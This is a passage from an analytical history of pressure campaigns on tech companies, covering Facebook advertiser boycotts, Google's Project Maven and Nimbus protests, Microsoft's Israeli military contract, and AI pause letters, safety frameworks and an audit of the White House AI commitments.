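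The campaign meets most of the tests for credit. The promises matched the demands, they came after the campaign began, and no new law or competitor explains them. Money was probably not Facebook's only reason, since a dozen or so advertisers provided a small part of its income. Jaclyn Friedman, who ran the group, said the company was already talking to organisers two days after the letter appeared. The demand was also easy to grant, because the campaigners were largely asking Facebook to enforce its own rule. According to The Amazing Facebook World's *Facebook explains policy on hate speech and other harmful content* (2013), the company's definition of hate speech already covered attacks on people for their sex or gender.

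The written rules changed little. *Scope Creep* (2023), a history of platforms' hate-speech policies by The Future of Free Speech, a think tank that favours broad speech rights, calls the 2013 revision minor and dates the next major update to 2015. After the Guardian published Facebook's internal moderation manuals in 2017, HRonlinePH's *Joint statement on Facebook's internal guidelines for content moderation* (2017), by groups that help women facing online abuse, called the company's record "one step forward, one step back".

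### Stop Hate for Profit, 2020

Seven years later a much larger coalition tried the same tactic. On 17 June 2020, in the weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, the Anti-Defamation League, the NAACP, Color of Change and other groups asked businesses to stop advertising on Facebook and Instagram for July. Stop Hate for Profit's *Facebook Product Recommendations* lists ten demands, which in summary were:

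1. a permanent civil rights office, led by a member of top management;
2. regular independent audits of hate and misinformation, with public results;
3. refunds for advertisers whose advertisements ran beside content that Facebook later removed;
4. removal of groups devoted to white supremacy, militias, antisemitism, violent conspiracies, vaccine misinformation or climate denial;
5. policy changes to curb radicalisation;
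6. an end to recommending groups and content associated with hate;
7. automatic flagging of hateful posts in private groups for human review;
8. an end to politicians' exemptions, and removal of misinformation about voting;
9. expert teams to review hate and harassment aimed at people's identity;
10. a live employee whom victims of severe harassment could contact.

More than 1,100 advertisers joined the advertising boycott of Facebook, according to Fortune (2020). On 26 June Unilever, one of the world's largest advertisers, said it would stop advertising on Facebook in the United States for the rest of the year, and Facebook's shares fell by about 8 per cent. The shares recovered within two weeks.

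Axios' *Facebook hate-speech boycott had little effect on revenue* (2020) explains why so many famous brands made so little difference. Facebook had more than 9 million active advertisers, up from about a million in 2013, and most were small businesses with few other places to go. No small group of buyers controlled this market the way British supermarkets controlled theirs in 1999. At the end of July, Facebook (2020) reported second-quarter revenue of $18.69 billion, up 11 per cent on the year before. It listed the boycott as one of four factors in its outlook and expected third-quarter advertising revenue to grow by about 10 per cent. In October, Facebook (2020) reported that advertising revenue had grown by 22 per cent and total revenue had reached $21.47 billion. Total revenue rose 33 per cent in the fourth quarter, to $28.07 billion (Facebook, 2021).

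The pandemic was moving shopping online, which Facebook itself gave as a reason for the strong demand, so revenue might have grown even faster without the boycott. But any loss was too small to threaten the company. Investors could not force Facebook to meet the boycott's demands either, because Zuckerberg's shares carry a majority of the votes.

Zuckerberg met the organisers on 7 July. In a statement on the NAACP's website, they said he had addressed only the first demand and had refused to promise that the new civil rights post would have top-management rank. He did not offer automatic refunds. Facebook acted on several demands over the following year. In January 2021 it hired Roy Austin, a civil rights lawyer, as a vice president, below the rank the campaign had asked for. It paid the accountants EY to check its published moderation figures, a narrower task than the audit of hate and misinformation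 in the second demand. It banned the QAnon conspiracy movement and Holocaust denial in October 2020, and later stopped recommending political groups to users. It did not remove climate denial or end politicians' exemption from fact-checking. A year after the boycott the coalition called progress "minimal at best" and repeated its demands.

The boycott may not have caused even these changes. Sandberg said Facebook was working on hate "not because of pressure from advertisers", and Zuckerberg told employees in leaked remarks that he would not change policy over a small percentage of revenue. Both had reason to deny that pressure worked. Yet on 26 June, the day Unilever withdrew, Zuckerberg had announced stricter rules on hateful advertisements and on posts that discourage voting. Other causes included a presidential election, violence linked to QAnon, and a separate campaign in which Holocaust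 survivors recorded video appeals to Zuckerberg. The boycott probably sped up decisions already under discussion.

### An auditor and a court

In May 2018, after years of complaints from civil rights groups, Facebook appointed Laura Murphy, a former head of the American Civil Liberties Union's legislative office, to audit its effect on civil rights. In the *Civil Rights Audit Final Report*, produced with the law firm Relman Colfax, Murphy writes that Facebook had not at first committed to publishing any reports and that its top management was not actively engaged. She credits pressure from advocates for changing that. Facebook was also working against some of those advocates. In November 2018 the New York Times revealed that a public relations firm Facebook employed had encouraged reporters to look into the finances of Color of Change and its links to the investor George Soros. Facebook dropped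 the firm, and a few weeks later Murphy published her first update.

The final report came out on 8 July 2020, the day after the boycott meeting. Murphy praised some progress but called several decisions serious setbacks, above all Facebook's choice to leave up posts by President Trump that made false claims about postal voting. As an auditor, she had no power to overrule the company, though her criticism could embarrass it. The audit's most visible result, the civil rights vice president, was also the boycott's first demand, so both campaigns deserve credit for it.

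The Oversight Board has more power, but over a much narrower range of decisions. Zuckerberg suggested in April 2018 that Facebook might need something like a supreme court for disputes over content. The company published a charter in 2019, put $130 million into an independent trust and named the first 20 members in May 2020. The company must follow the board's rulings on individual posts, but it only has to respond publicly to its policy recommendations. After a case about a satirical post on the Armenian genocide, for example, Meta agreed to explain in its hate-speech rules how it treats satire, but said it needed to study a proposal to tell users when a single post broke several rules.

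No major campaign had demanded an appeals body like Facebook's Oversight Board. When the board opened in October 2020, it heard appeals only from users whose posts Facebook had removed. The boycott's central complaint was that Facebook left hateful posts up, and users could not appeal those decisions until April 2021.

The Oversight Board's most famous case shows both its independence and its limits. Facebook suspended Trump indefinitely after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and Stop Hate for Profit wanted the ban made permanent. In May the board upheld the suspension but ruled that Facebook could not make it indefinite, because its rules included no such penalty. Facebook then set the suspension at two years and restored the accounts in early 2023.

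### Instagram for children

In March 2021 BuzzFeed News revealed that Facebook was building a version of Instagram for children under 13, who are not allowed on the main service. Three kinds of pressure followed, and their dates help distinguish them.

In April the Campaign for a Commercial-Free Childhood, now called Fairplay, organised a letter from dozens of groups and experts asking Zuckerberg to cancel the project, arguing that it would harm young children's privacy and wellbeing. Facebook answered that children were already online and lying about their age, and promised that the service would carry no advertisements. In May, 44 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states and territories, made the same request. They cited an earlier flaw in Facebook's Messenger Kids app that had let children into group chats with strangers. Attorneys general can sue, so their letter carried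 a threat that Fairplay's did not, but Facebook kept building the service.

On 14 September 2021 the Wall Street Journal published internal Facebook research that Frances Haugen, a former employee, had copied. Among teenage girls who felt bad about their bodies, 32 per cent told Facebook's researchers that Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that the sample was small and that many teenagers found the service helpful. On 27 September, three days before a Senate hearing on the story, Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced that he was pausing Instagram Kids, a planned version for children under 13. He said he still believed in the project and wanted time to talk to parents, experts and regulators.

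The leak therefore explains when Facebook paused its Instagram for under-13s, since five months of campaigning and four months of official pressure had not stopped the work. It does not explain why Facebook gave up that product, because the leaked research concerned teenagers who already used Instagram. Facebook kept the existing service running, promised new tools for parents, and paused a product that nobody used yet and that Fairplay and the attorneys general had made controversial. Monsanto had likewise deferred its modified wheat while it kept selling modified maize and soya. By the end of 2025 Meta had still not released an Instagram for under-13s.

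### The reversal of January 2025

On 7 January 2025, less than two weeks before Trump returned to office, Zuckerberg announced that Meta would end third-party fact-checking in the United States. Meta had started the programme in December 2016, amid criticism over false news during that year's election. It paid outside organisations to rate posts, which it then labelled and showed to fewer people. Meta replaced the US programme with community notes, which are corrections written by users that appear only when people who usually disagree rate them helpful. It also stopped scanning automatically for less serious violations and began relying on users to report them.

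The same day, Meta loosened its hate-speech rules. The new rules let users call gay and transgender people mentally ill, with Meta saying that such claims are part of political and religious debate. Meta also deleted a ban on describing women as household objects or property. That partly undid what women's groups had sought in 2013, though Meta still banned threats of sexual violence. Three days later, the company ended its main diversity programmes.

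Meta argued that its moderation had grown too strict and made too many mistakes. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote that the company had removed millions of posts a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of those removals may have been errors. He argued that fact-checkers, like everyone else, had biases that affected what they chose to check, and that a platform should not forbid what people may say on television or in Congress. Zuckerberg acknowledged that Meta would catch less harmful content, but said it would also wrongly remove fewer innocent posts.

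Some evidence supports this argument. Meta reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by about half between the last quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, while bullying and violent content became slightly more common. Meta's figures measure how often users saw content that broke the new, looser rules, so they cannot show how much more abuse the old rules would have caught.

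Zuckerberg may have made the change partly out of conviction, since he had defended broad free expression in a speech at Georgetown University in 2019. But politics explains the timing better. Trump had threatened him with prison in 2024, and when a reporter asked whether Meta was responding to those threats, Trump said, "Probably." Advertisers also had less freedom to object than in 2020. In August 2024, X, formerly Twitter, had sued an advertisers' alliance that set standards for the content ads would appear beside, and the alliance closed within days.

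The concessions that survived were mostly those that had stopped a product or that someone outside the company could enforce. Beacon never returned, and a court settlement had forbidden it. Meta had still not released Instagram for children, and dozens of states were by then suing the company over harm to young users. The ban on Holocaust denial was an exception, because Meta could have withdrawn it alone but kept it. The Oversight Board also survived, and in April 2025 it criticised Meta for announcing the new rules "hastily" and without showing that it had first assessed their effect on human rights. The Board recommended that Meta assess that effect and publish the results, but it had no power to restore the old rules.

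## Employee campaigns against military contracts, 2018 to 2025

Facebook could withstand losing a thousand advertisers because it had millions of others. Google had no surplus of machine-learning engineers in 2018, and its employees used that scarcity to make the company give up a military contract.

### Project Maven

The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in April 2017 because its drones were recording far more video than its analysts could watch. The project's software identified vehicles and other objects in the footage, in up to 38 categories, and let the military track individuals as they came and went. The military reportedly began using it against the Islamic State in December 2017, according to Conger and Cameron's *Google Is Helping the Pentagon Build AI for Drones*.

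Google joined Project Maven in September 2017 on an 18-month contract. The Intercept's *Leaked Emails Show Google Expected Lucrative Military Drone AI Work to Grow* (2018) reported on internal emails about the expected revenue. Aileen Black, of the defence sales team, wrote that Google would receive $15 million over the 18 months and that she expected spending on the programme to reach $250 million a year. She tied the deal to JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth $10 billion over ten years. The Pentagon was also speeding up Google's security certification, which she called "priceless".

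Google's role was secret. The company worked through another contractor, ECS Federal, and the Pentagon had agreed not to mention Google without the company's approval. Fei-Fei Li, the head scientist at Google Cloud, warned colleagues that the subject was "red meat to the media". Black thought the news would leak eventually and wanted Google to announce the deal on its own terms, but Google never did.

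In early 2018 someone shared details of the project on an internal mailing list, and employees were angry. Conger and Cameron broke the story on the technology site Gizmodo in March. Google replied that it was supplying open-source tools that flagged images for people to review, "for non-offensive uses only". It also said it was working on policies for military uses of machine learning.

Employees then wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel Maven. *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract* (Gray, 2018) reports that they also asked him to draft, publish and enforce a clear policy keeping Google and its contractors out of warfare technology. About 3,000 had signed the letter by April and more than 4,000 by June. About a dozen resigned. Diane Greene, who ran the cloud business, told a staff meeting that the contract was worth "only" $9 million,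 but on 31 May The Intercept published the emails with the higher figures.

The next morning Greene told cloud staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). That afternoon an organiser emailed the signatories, "Today was big," and told them Greene had promised not to pursue similar Pentagon contracts, The Star (2018) reported.

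### What the petition achieved

Greene also told staff that Google had "always said this was an 18-month contract", suggesting that it was simply letting the work end on schedule. But the emails make this hard to believe. Google's sales staff expected the programme to grow enormously, and the Pentagon had put a further $100 million into Maven a month after the story broke. Google saw Maven as the way into a $10 billion contract, so it would normally have tried to renew it.

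No new law or lost customer explains the decision either. Bad publicity might, since Li was worried about headlines months before the petition existed. But the press learned of Maven from upset employees, so most of the coverage resulted from the staff campaign. According to Android Authority (2018), Greene told staff at the meeting that the backlash had been bad for the company. Executives usually deny giving way to pressure, so her admission is good evidence that it influenced the decision.

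Google came close to meeting the first demand but did not fully meet it, because employees had asked it to cancel the contract and it kept working on it for nine more months. The promise about similar contracts is less certain, since it comes from an organiser's email. Belfield notes that Google dropped out of the bidding for JEDI in October 2018. That fits the promise, though Google may have had another reason, since in March it still had no cloud product designed to hold secret data, while Amazon and Microsoft did.

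Luders had to reconstruct managers' costs from internal documents, and the Maven emails provide some of the same evidence for Google. They show that conceding would cost Google little immediately but perhaps a great deal later. The cost of disruption has to be inferred, because the emails don't cover it. A dozen resignations did Google little direct harm, but managers could not know how many of the 4,000 signatories would follow. Belfield's account of a scarce and coherent workforce explains why they would want to avoid that risk.

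### The AI Principles and their removal

On 7 June 2018 Pichai published the policy that the petition had asked for. Alongside seven general aims, Google listed four kinds of AI it would not design or deploy:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks;
- weapons, and other technologies whose principal purpose is to injure people or directly help to do so;
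- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms;
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights.

This was a narrower promise than employees wanted. They had asked Google to stay out of warfare technology altogether, but Pichai wrote that the company would keep working with the military on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. Google could have argued that Maven was allowed under the new promise, because it had always described the software as a tool that flagged images for human analysts, and injuring people is not the principal purpose of such a tool.

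The promise also had no one outside the company to enforce it. A later version of Google's *AI Principles* ended its list of exclusions with "this list may evolve".

On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Love, Solon and Alba (2025), in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, compared the page with earlier screenshots and found that the section titled "AI applications we will not pursue" was gone. According to The Star's *Google drops pledge not to use artificial intelligence for weapons* (2025), Google instead promised "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence to keep its work in line with users' goals, social responsibility and widely accepted principles of international law.

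In 2018, Google promised to weigh benefits against risks across its AI work, but it ruled out weapons regardless of the benefits. In 2025 it removed that ban and kept the promise to weigh benefits against risks, so under the new wording it would assess a weapons project the same way as its other AI work.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice president, gave the reasons in Google's *Responsible AI*. They wrote that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a technology that billions of people used, and that governments and standards bodies had since published their own frameworks. They also described a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead it, and that companies should work with governments that share democratic values to build AI that "supports national security".

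The first two reasons explain why Google might want to rewrite a seven-year-old document, but only the third supports dropping a ban on weapons. If democratic countries need good AI to defend themselves, then a leading American company's refusal to help them has a downside that Google's 2018 principles did not mention. But Hassabis and Manyika never made this argument openly. Their post does not use the word "weapons" or tell readers that Google had removed a pledge. Fortune (2025) reported that Google pointed to the post when a reporter asked about the change, and noted that Pichai had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks before. Meta had loosened its own rules a month before Google did, in the same political climate.

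*Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles, Breaking Promise to Limit Military Use* (2025), by the American privacy group EPIC, traces Google's 2018 AI principles to the outcry over Project Maven. If that is right, the campaign won a written ban on weapons work that lasted six years and eight months. In 2026 Google let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks for any lawful purpose.

### Organising after Maven

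Employees had learned about Maven from an internal mailing list, and Google later closed many such lists. Laura Nolan, who resigned over the project, told Fortune's Beatrice Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, that the company "very much started to crack down on internal communication" and also shut down its internal social network. "It is harder to organize internally now," she said. Google may have had other reasons to retire old systems, but staff lost channels where thousands of people could find and discuss a colleague's project.

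Each campaign depended on someone finding out about the project. In August 2018 Google employees discovered Project Dragonfly, a secret plan for a censored search engine in China, and organised another open letter. Belfield quotes two of them warning that staff protests against "the latest dubious project cannot be our only safeguard against unethical decisions".

Laura Nolan also thinks that layoffs and cost-cutting have weakened employees' bargaining position, and that companies hope AI may replace some engineers. *The Future of Tech Labor* (Sum, Konvicka and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar decline, based on interviews with 44 people who had organised workers at 28 American workplaces. It reports that dismissals and other retaliation have become more common. Many foreign engineers hold visas tied to their employer, so losing a job can mean leaving the country. The study covers only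 organisers, and three of the four researchers had been heavily involved in union campaigns, so it is better evidence of what organisers face than of what most engineers think. It still suggests why the threat of resignation, so effective in 2018, might frighten managers less a few years later.

### Project Nimbus

In 2021 Google and Amazon jointly won Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract to supply the Israeli government with cloud computing and AI. Workers at both companies, campaigning as No Tech for Apartheid, asked them to drop the contract. The group told Fortune (2024) that it had not heard from any executive in three years.

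Google denied that its weapons pledge, which was still in force, applied to Nimbus. It said Nimbus ran on its ordinary commercial cloud and did not cover classified or especially sensitive work, or military work connected with weapons or intelligence. In response, employees cited a *Time* report that Google had supplied cloud services to Israel's Ministry of Defense. The 2018 principles did not settle the argument, because they treated general-purpose tools more leniently than systems built for one customer, and a cloud platform is a highly general product.

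On 16 April 2024, six months into Israel's war in Gaza, dozens of employees occupied Google offices in New York and Sunnyvale, California. The sit-ins lasted nearly ten hours, according to Alba and Love (2024), and police arrested nine people for trespassing. Google dismissed 28 employees the next day. Its head of security, Chris Rackow, wrote in a memo that protesters had taken over office space, defaced property and physically impeded colleagues (SiliconANGLE, *Google fires 28 workers over sit-in protesting its business ties with Israel*, 2024). Pichai told staff that Google was "a business" and that they should not use it "to fight over disruptive issues or debate politics".

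Google fired a second group of workers on 22 April. The campaign counted more than 20 dismissals in this round and about 50 in total, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Google fired at least 20 additional workers after last week’s Gaza protest* (2024). Google confirmed the second round but gave no number. It said that every person it dismissed had been "personally and definitively involved in disruptive activity" inside its buildings. One of the dismissed workers disputed this in Berger's *Ex-Googler and Palestinian-American fired for opposing Project Nimbus speaks out* (2024). He said he had gone in briefly to meet the protesters and take a group photograph, then stood outside with a sign.

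Google had responded to the Maven petition with meetings and a concession. The tactic was different in 2024, and an employer can dismiss people for occupying an office far more easily than for signing a letter. The contract was different too. Its terms became public in October 2025 through a joint investigation by the Guardian and two Israeli-Palestinian outlets, +972 Magazine and Local Call. According to +972's report, republished by The Wire, leaked Israeli documents indicate that Google and Amazon are not allowed to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if that use breaches their terms of service.

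Israeli officials asked for this clause because they worried that activists might press the companies, or win court orders in Europe, to make them cut Israel off, according to Dawn's account of the Guardian's report. In effect, the clause had made it harder for the companies to concede before most of the protests began. To meet the campaign's demand, Google would have had to break a contract with a government, whereas with Maven it only had to let one expire. The clause also undermines Google's public statement in 2024 that Israeli ministries had agreed to comply with its terms of service, because on this evidence Google could not have enforced those terms by withdrawing the service.

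The clause does not fully explain Google's response, though, because it did not prevent the company from replying to its employees, publishing an assessment of the contract's effects on human rights, or keeping the protesters on its staff.

### Microsoft cuts off a military unit

Microsoft employees ran a parallel campaign, No Azure for Apartheid, named after the company's cloud service, to demand that Microsoft end its contracts with the Israeli military. Microsoft fired two organisers in October 2024 after a vigil at its headquarters, and fired others in 2025 after they interrupted company events. Associated Press reports in early 2025 described the Israeli military's use of Azure and AI in the war. In May, Microsoft said a review had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza.

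On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with +972 and Local Call, reported that an Israeli military surveillance agency was using Azure to store recordings of phone calls collected through mass surveillance of Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Microsoft opened a second review on 15 August. Later that month protesters camped on its campus and occupied the office of its president, Brad Smith. Microsoft fired four more employees that month.

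On 25 September Smith told staff that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to a unit in Israel's Ministry of Defense. He wrote in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that investigators had looked only at Microsoft's own records, such as accounts, internal documents and messages, because the company does not read its customers' data. They had found evidence supporting parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled the subscriptions because its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians. Its cybersecurity work for Israel continued.

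Microsoft stopped some services to one unit of the Israeli military, an operational change that met a small part of the campaign's demands. Employees wanted the company to end all its work for the military.

### How much the Guardian's investigation explains

The order of events strongly suggests that the Guardian's reporting prompted Microsoft to act. By May 2025, Microsoft had faced months of protest and critical reporting, and had responded with a review that cleared it. It opened another review within nine days of the Guardian's article, and within seven weeks it had cut off services the Guardian had written about. Smith thanked the Guardian and said its sources had information that Microsoft's customer privacy commitments prevented it from obtaining. He told employees that he knew many of them cared about the subject, but did not mention the protests or the dismissals.

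Smith had a motive not to credit the protesters, since crediting people Microsoft had just dismissed would have encouraged more sit-ins. He wrote that the Guardian's reports drew only "in part" on sources outside Microsoft, so employees may have supplied some of the evidence. The campaign had also kept the subject in front of managers for more than a year, and without it Microsoft might have answered the article with only a statement. The storage in the Netherlands may also have contributed, since it could have exposed the company to European privacy law. The Guardian's investigation probably determined the timing and scope of the change, and staff pressure probably made a second dismissive review harder to defend.

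Google's Nimbus protesters objected to the whole contract and had to argue about how Israel might be using it. The Guardian's investigation of Microsoft identified one customer, one use and a rule that the use appeared to break, so Microsoft could describe the cut as enforcement of its existing terms and avoid taking a position on the war. The harm was also easier to trace, which is the first of the factors that Pi and colleagues think decide such disputes. Microsoft had less to lose as well, because it could switch off a few subscriptions and keep the rest of its Israeli business. Both companies punished protesters, so dismissals don't explain why only Microsoft made a change.

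EFF, an American digital-rights group, later urged Google and Amazon not to wait for a similar exposure before acting. It asked them to commission an independent assessment of Nimbus and to commit to suspending services wherever there was a credible risk of serious harm, even without proof of misuse. Under the leaked terms, the companies may have given up the right to suspend services on those grounds.

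Microsoft also bid for Nimbus but lost, partly because it refused some of Israel's terms, according to a Guardian report cited in Engadget's *Google and Amazon's Israeli cloud contracts reportedly require them to sidestep legal*. That refusal, made before Microsoft's employees began to campaign, helped two competitors win the larger contract. It may also be part of the reason Microsoft was free to cut off a military unit years later, in 2025.

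## Open letters on AI risk and the first safety frameworks, 2023 to 2026

The employees who protested at Google and Microsoft wanted their companies to drop particular customers. In spring 2023, thousands of people signed a letter asking every AI company to suspend its core work.

### The pause letter

The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March, called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 earlier that month. The letter asked for a public and verifiable pause that included every key developer, and for governments to impose one if the companies did not agree quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023)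 explained that other AI research could continue and that existing products could stay on sale.

The institute is a non-profit whose founders include Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 early signatories, among them Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the total later reached 31,810. Musk's xAI would soon compete with the companies he was asking to stop. The letter quoted OpenAI's statement from February that developers might "at some point" need independent review before training new systems, and added, "That point is now."

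Sundar Pichai answered for Google on a podcast on 31 March. *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* (Mollman, 2023) reports that the interviewers asked why he could not simply email his engineers and tell them to stop. "But if others aren't doing that, so what does that mean?" he replied. The store managers in Austin who would not desegregate alone had reasoned the same way. Pichai thought a pause could not work without governments, and he agreed that AI needed regulation. But the signatories had asked for a pause that covered every major developer, and Pichai did not offer to stop if the others did.

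Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded two weeks later at an event at MIT. He said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause", SiliconANGLE (2023) reported. He agreed with parts of it and said OpenAI had spent more than six months studying GPT-4 between training and release, according to Business Insider. He also said OpenAI was not training a successor to GPT-4. That was close to what the signatories wanted, but Altman did not call it a concession, and OpenAI offered no outside verification of the claim.

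No company paused, as Luders's model predicts when a demand is expensive to meet and cheap to refuse.

### One sentence on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The New York Times' *AI Poses Risk of Extinction, Industry Leaders Warn* reported more than 350 signatories, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Microsoft's chief technology officer also signed, but CIO Dive noted that nobody from Amazon did. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) pointed out that Altman had found the first letter lacking in nuance, although the one he signed had hardly any.

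The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* did not commit the signatories' companies to anything. It assigns no tasks, sets no dates and does not mention training, so an executive could sign it and still approve a larger model. On the scale of responses it counts as a statement, which is all it was meant to be. Its stated purpose was to open up discussion and show how many experts took the most severe risks seriously, and it succeeded. After May 2023 the heads of three leading companies could not easily dismiss the danger as science fiction, and later campaigners could quote them.

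### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies made eight promises to the Biden administration. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed first, eight more companies followed in September, and Apple joined a year later. Of the seven frontier AI companies, only xAI never signed. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, set out what they promised:

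1. to have staff and outsiders attack their models in search of dangers, such as help with weapons or hacking (a practice called red-teaming);
2. to share information about risks with governments and one another;
3. to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who stole them could use to run the model;
4. to reward outsiders who find and report flaws;
5. to develop ways of marking or tracing AI-made sound and images;
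6. to publish what their models can do, where they fail and how they performed in safety tests;
7. to study risks to society, including bias and loss of privacy;
8. to apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and to help workers and citizens understand it.

The companies intended to keep their promises to the White House until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The White House set no penalty for breaking the promises and no system for checking compliance. In July 2023, the promises covered only models more powerful than any then released, largely the same models that the pause letter's signatories wanted nobody to train. The companies promised to test those models and continued building them.

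### The first safety frameworks

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. If a model passed a threshold, such as being able to help someone make biological weapons, Anthropic would have to bring in stricter safeguards, and pause if it could not do so in time. The policy grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels. Level 3, which Anthropic first activated in May 2025, includes software that screens requests and answers for dangerous content, and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic left level 4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards much more capable models would need.

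OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Days later, at a summit in Seoul, companies from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to publish similar frameworks and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. Campaigners relied on these commitments in a 2025 dispute over Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

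### What the letters contributed

All these measures came after the pause letter, so it could have influenced them, but they match its requests poorly. The companies ignored its main request, a pause, though a few secondary ones, such as watermarking and outside testing, reappear among the White House promises. The companies also wrote their own frameworks and judged their own compliance, whereas the signatories had wanted shared rules and independent auditors.

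Government pressure explains the White House promises better than the open letters do. Vice-President Kamala Harris had called the heads of four companies to a meeting on 4 May 2023, before the extinction statement came out. The administration could also propose regulation, which gave it far more leverage than the letters had. The pause letter may have made officials keener to act, since it urged governments to step in and drew worldwide coverage, but no participant says so in the accounts considered here.

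The White House promises do not explain the frameworks so well, because none of the eight mentions capability thresholds or stopping. The idea came from people who test AI models for dangerous abilities. METR, a non-profit evaluator that was then part of another organisation, had examined GPT-4 before its release. Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, worked with METR in 2023 to develop the idea and pitch it to companies. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that they wanted to make companies hurry with safeguards, try out rules that governments might later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. He lists a large voluntary pause as "not a core goal".

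Karnofsky has an interest in that last point, since he now works at Anthropic, his wife is its president, and he wrote the account on the day the company dropped its promise to pause. But METR's 2023 post introducing the idea partly supports him. It advised companies to leave themselves room to continue if less careful rivals rushed ahead.

The pause letter helped the frameworks' supporters make their case, because it had brought the idea of a pause into public debate and they could offer a milder alternative. In a 2023 essay quoted in a LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky argued that far more people could agree on pausing under stated conditions than on pausing at once. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, titled his defence of the policies *RSPs are pauses done right*. He wrote that laboratories and governments did not know how to respond to "nebulous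 pause advocacy", whereas a scaling policy gave them something specific to adopt.

The companies also had commercial reasons to accept that answer. A framework required little of them in 2023, when the thresholds that would trigger expensive measures were years away. It could also reassure researchers who worried about what they were building. Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argues that Anthropic's staff gained "social license" to work there because people believed the policy was binding. That mattered to the company, probably because talent was scarce, as Belfield describes.

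Competition then spread the practice. Anthropic (2026) credits its policy with encouraging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar ones "within a few months", although Google DeepMind took eight. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research centre GovAI, eleven other companies had done so by early 2026. The first three frameworks predate the Seoul summit, but the summit probably prompted some of the later ones.

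The evidence suggests that the letters played a small part in producing the safety frameworks and joint promises. Evaluators designed the frameworks, governments pressed companies into making the promises, and the companies agreed because doing so required little of them.

### Auditing the White House promises

Wang and colleagues, who work at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, tested whether the 16 signatories had kept their promises. They split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the White House text. They scored each company on every indicator using only evidence the company itself had published by 31 December 2024, ignoring leaks and press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363, or 76 per cent. All four then discussed the rest until they agreed on a score.

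The average score was 53 per cent. The frontier companies did best:

| Company | Overall score | Indicators met on protecting model weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Google | 76.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | 66.7% | 0 of 3 |

None of the other ten scored above IBM's 53 per cent, and Apple came last with 13 per cent.

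The weakest area was the protection of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored nothing. Rewards for outsiders who report flaws had the next-lowest average, at 34 per cent. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared risk information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. No company met the indicator on helping citizens to understand AI. The highest average, 92 per cent for marking AI-made content, is misleading because half the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically.

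The scores measure what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Only the sixth promise required them to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their model weights. But other features of the method make the companies look better. Where the wording was vague, the researchers gave a point for any constructive step. Meta earned one for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse.

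A company could score highly without its promise having changed anything it did. Every company met the indicator on reporting what its models can do, which it would want to advertise anyway. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69 per cent and the September signatories 45 per cent, although both groups had more than 15 months to comply. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's normal business was already closer to what the White House asked for.

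They give three pieces of advice on wording future promises:

- Be precise: state the goal, and state what evidence will count as having met it.
- Fit the promise to the company. Some signatories mostly do not develop models, so it made little sense to ask them to guard model weights.
- Let the public check. A company could, for example, publish a report six months after signing that lists what it did for each promise and what it would not have done otherwise.

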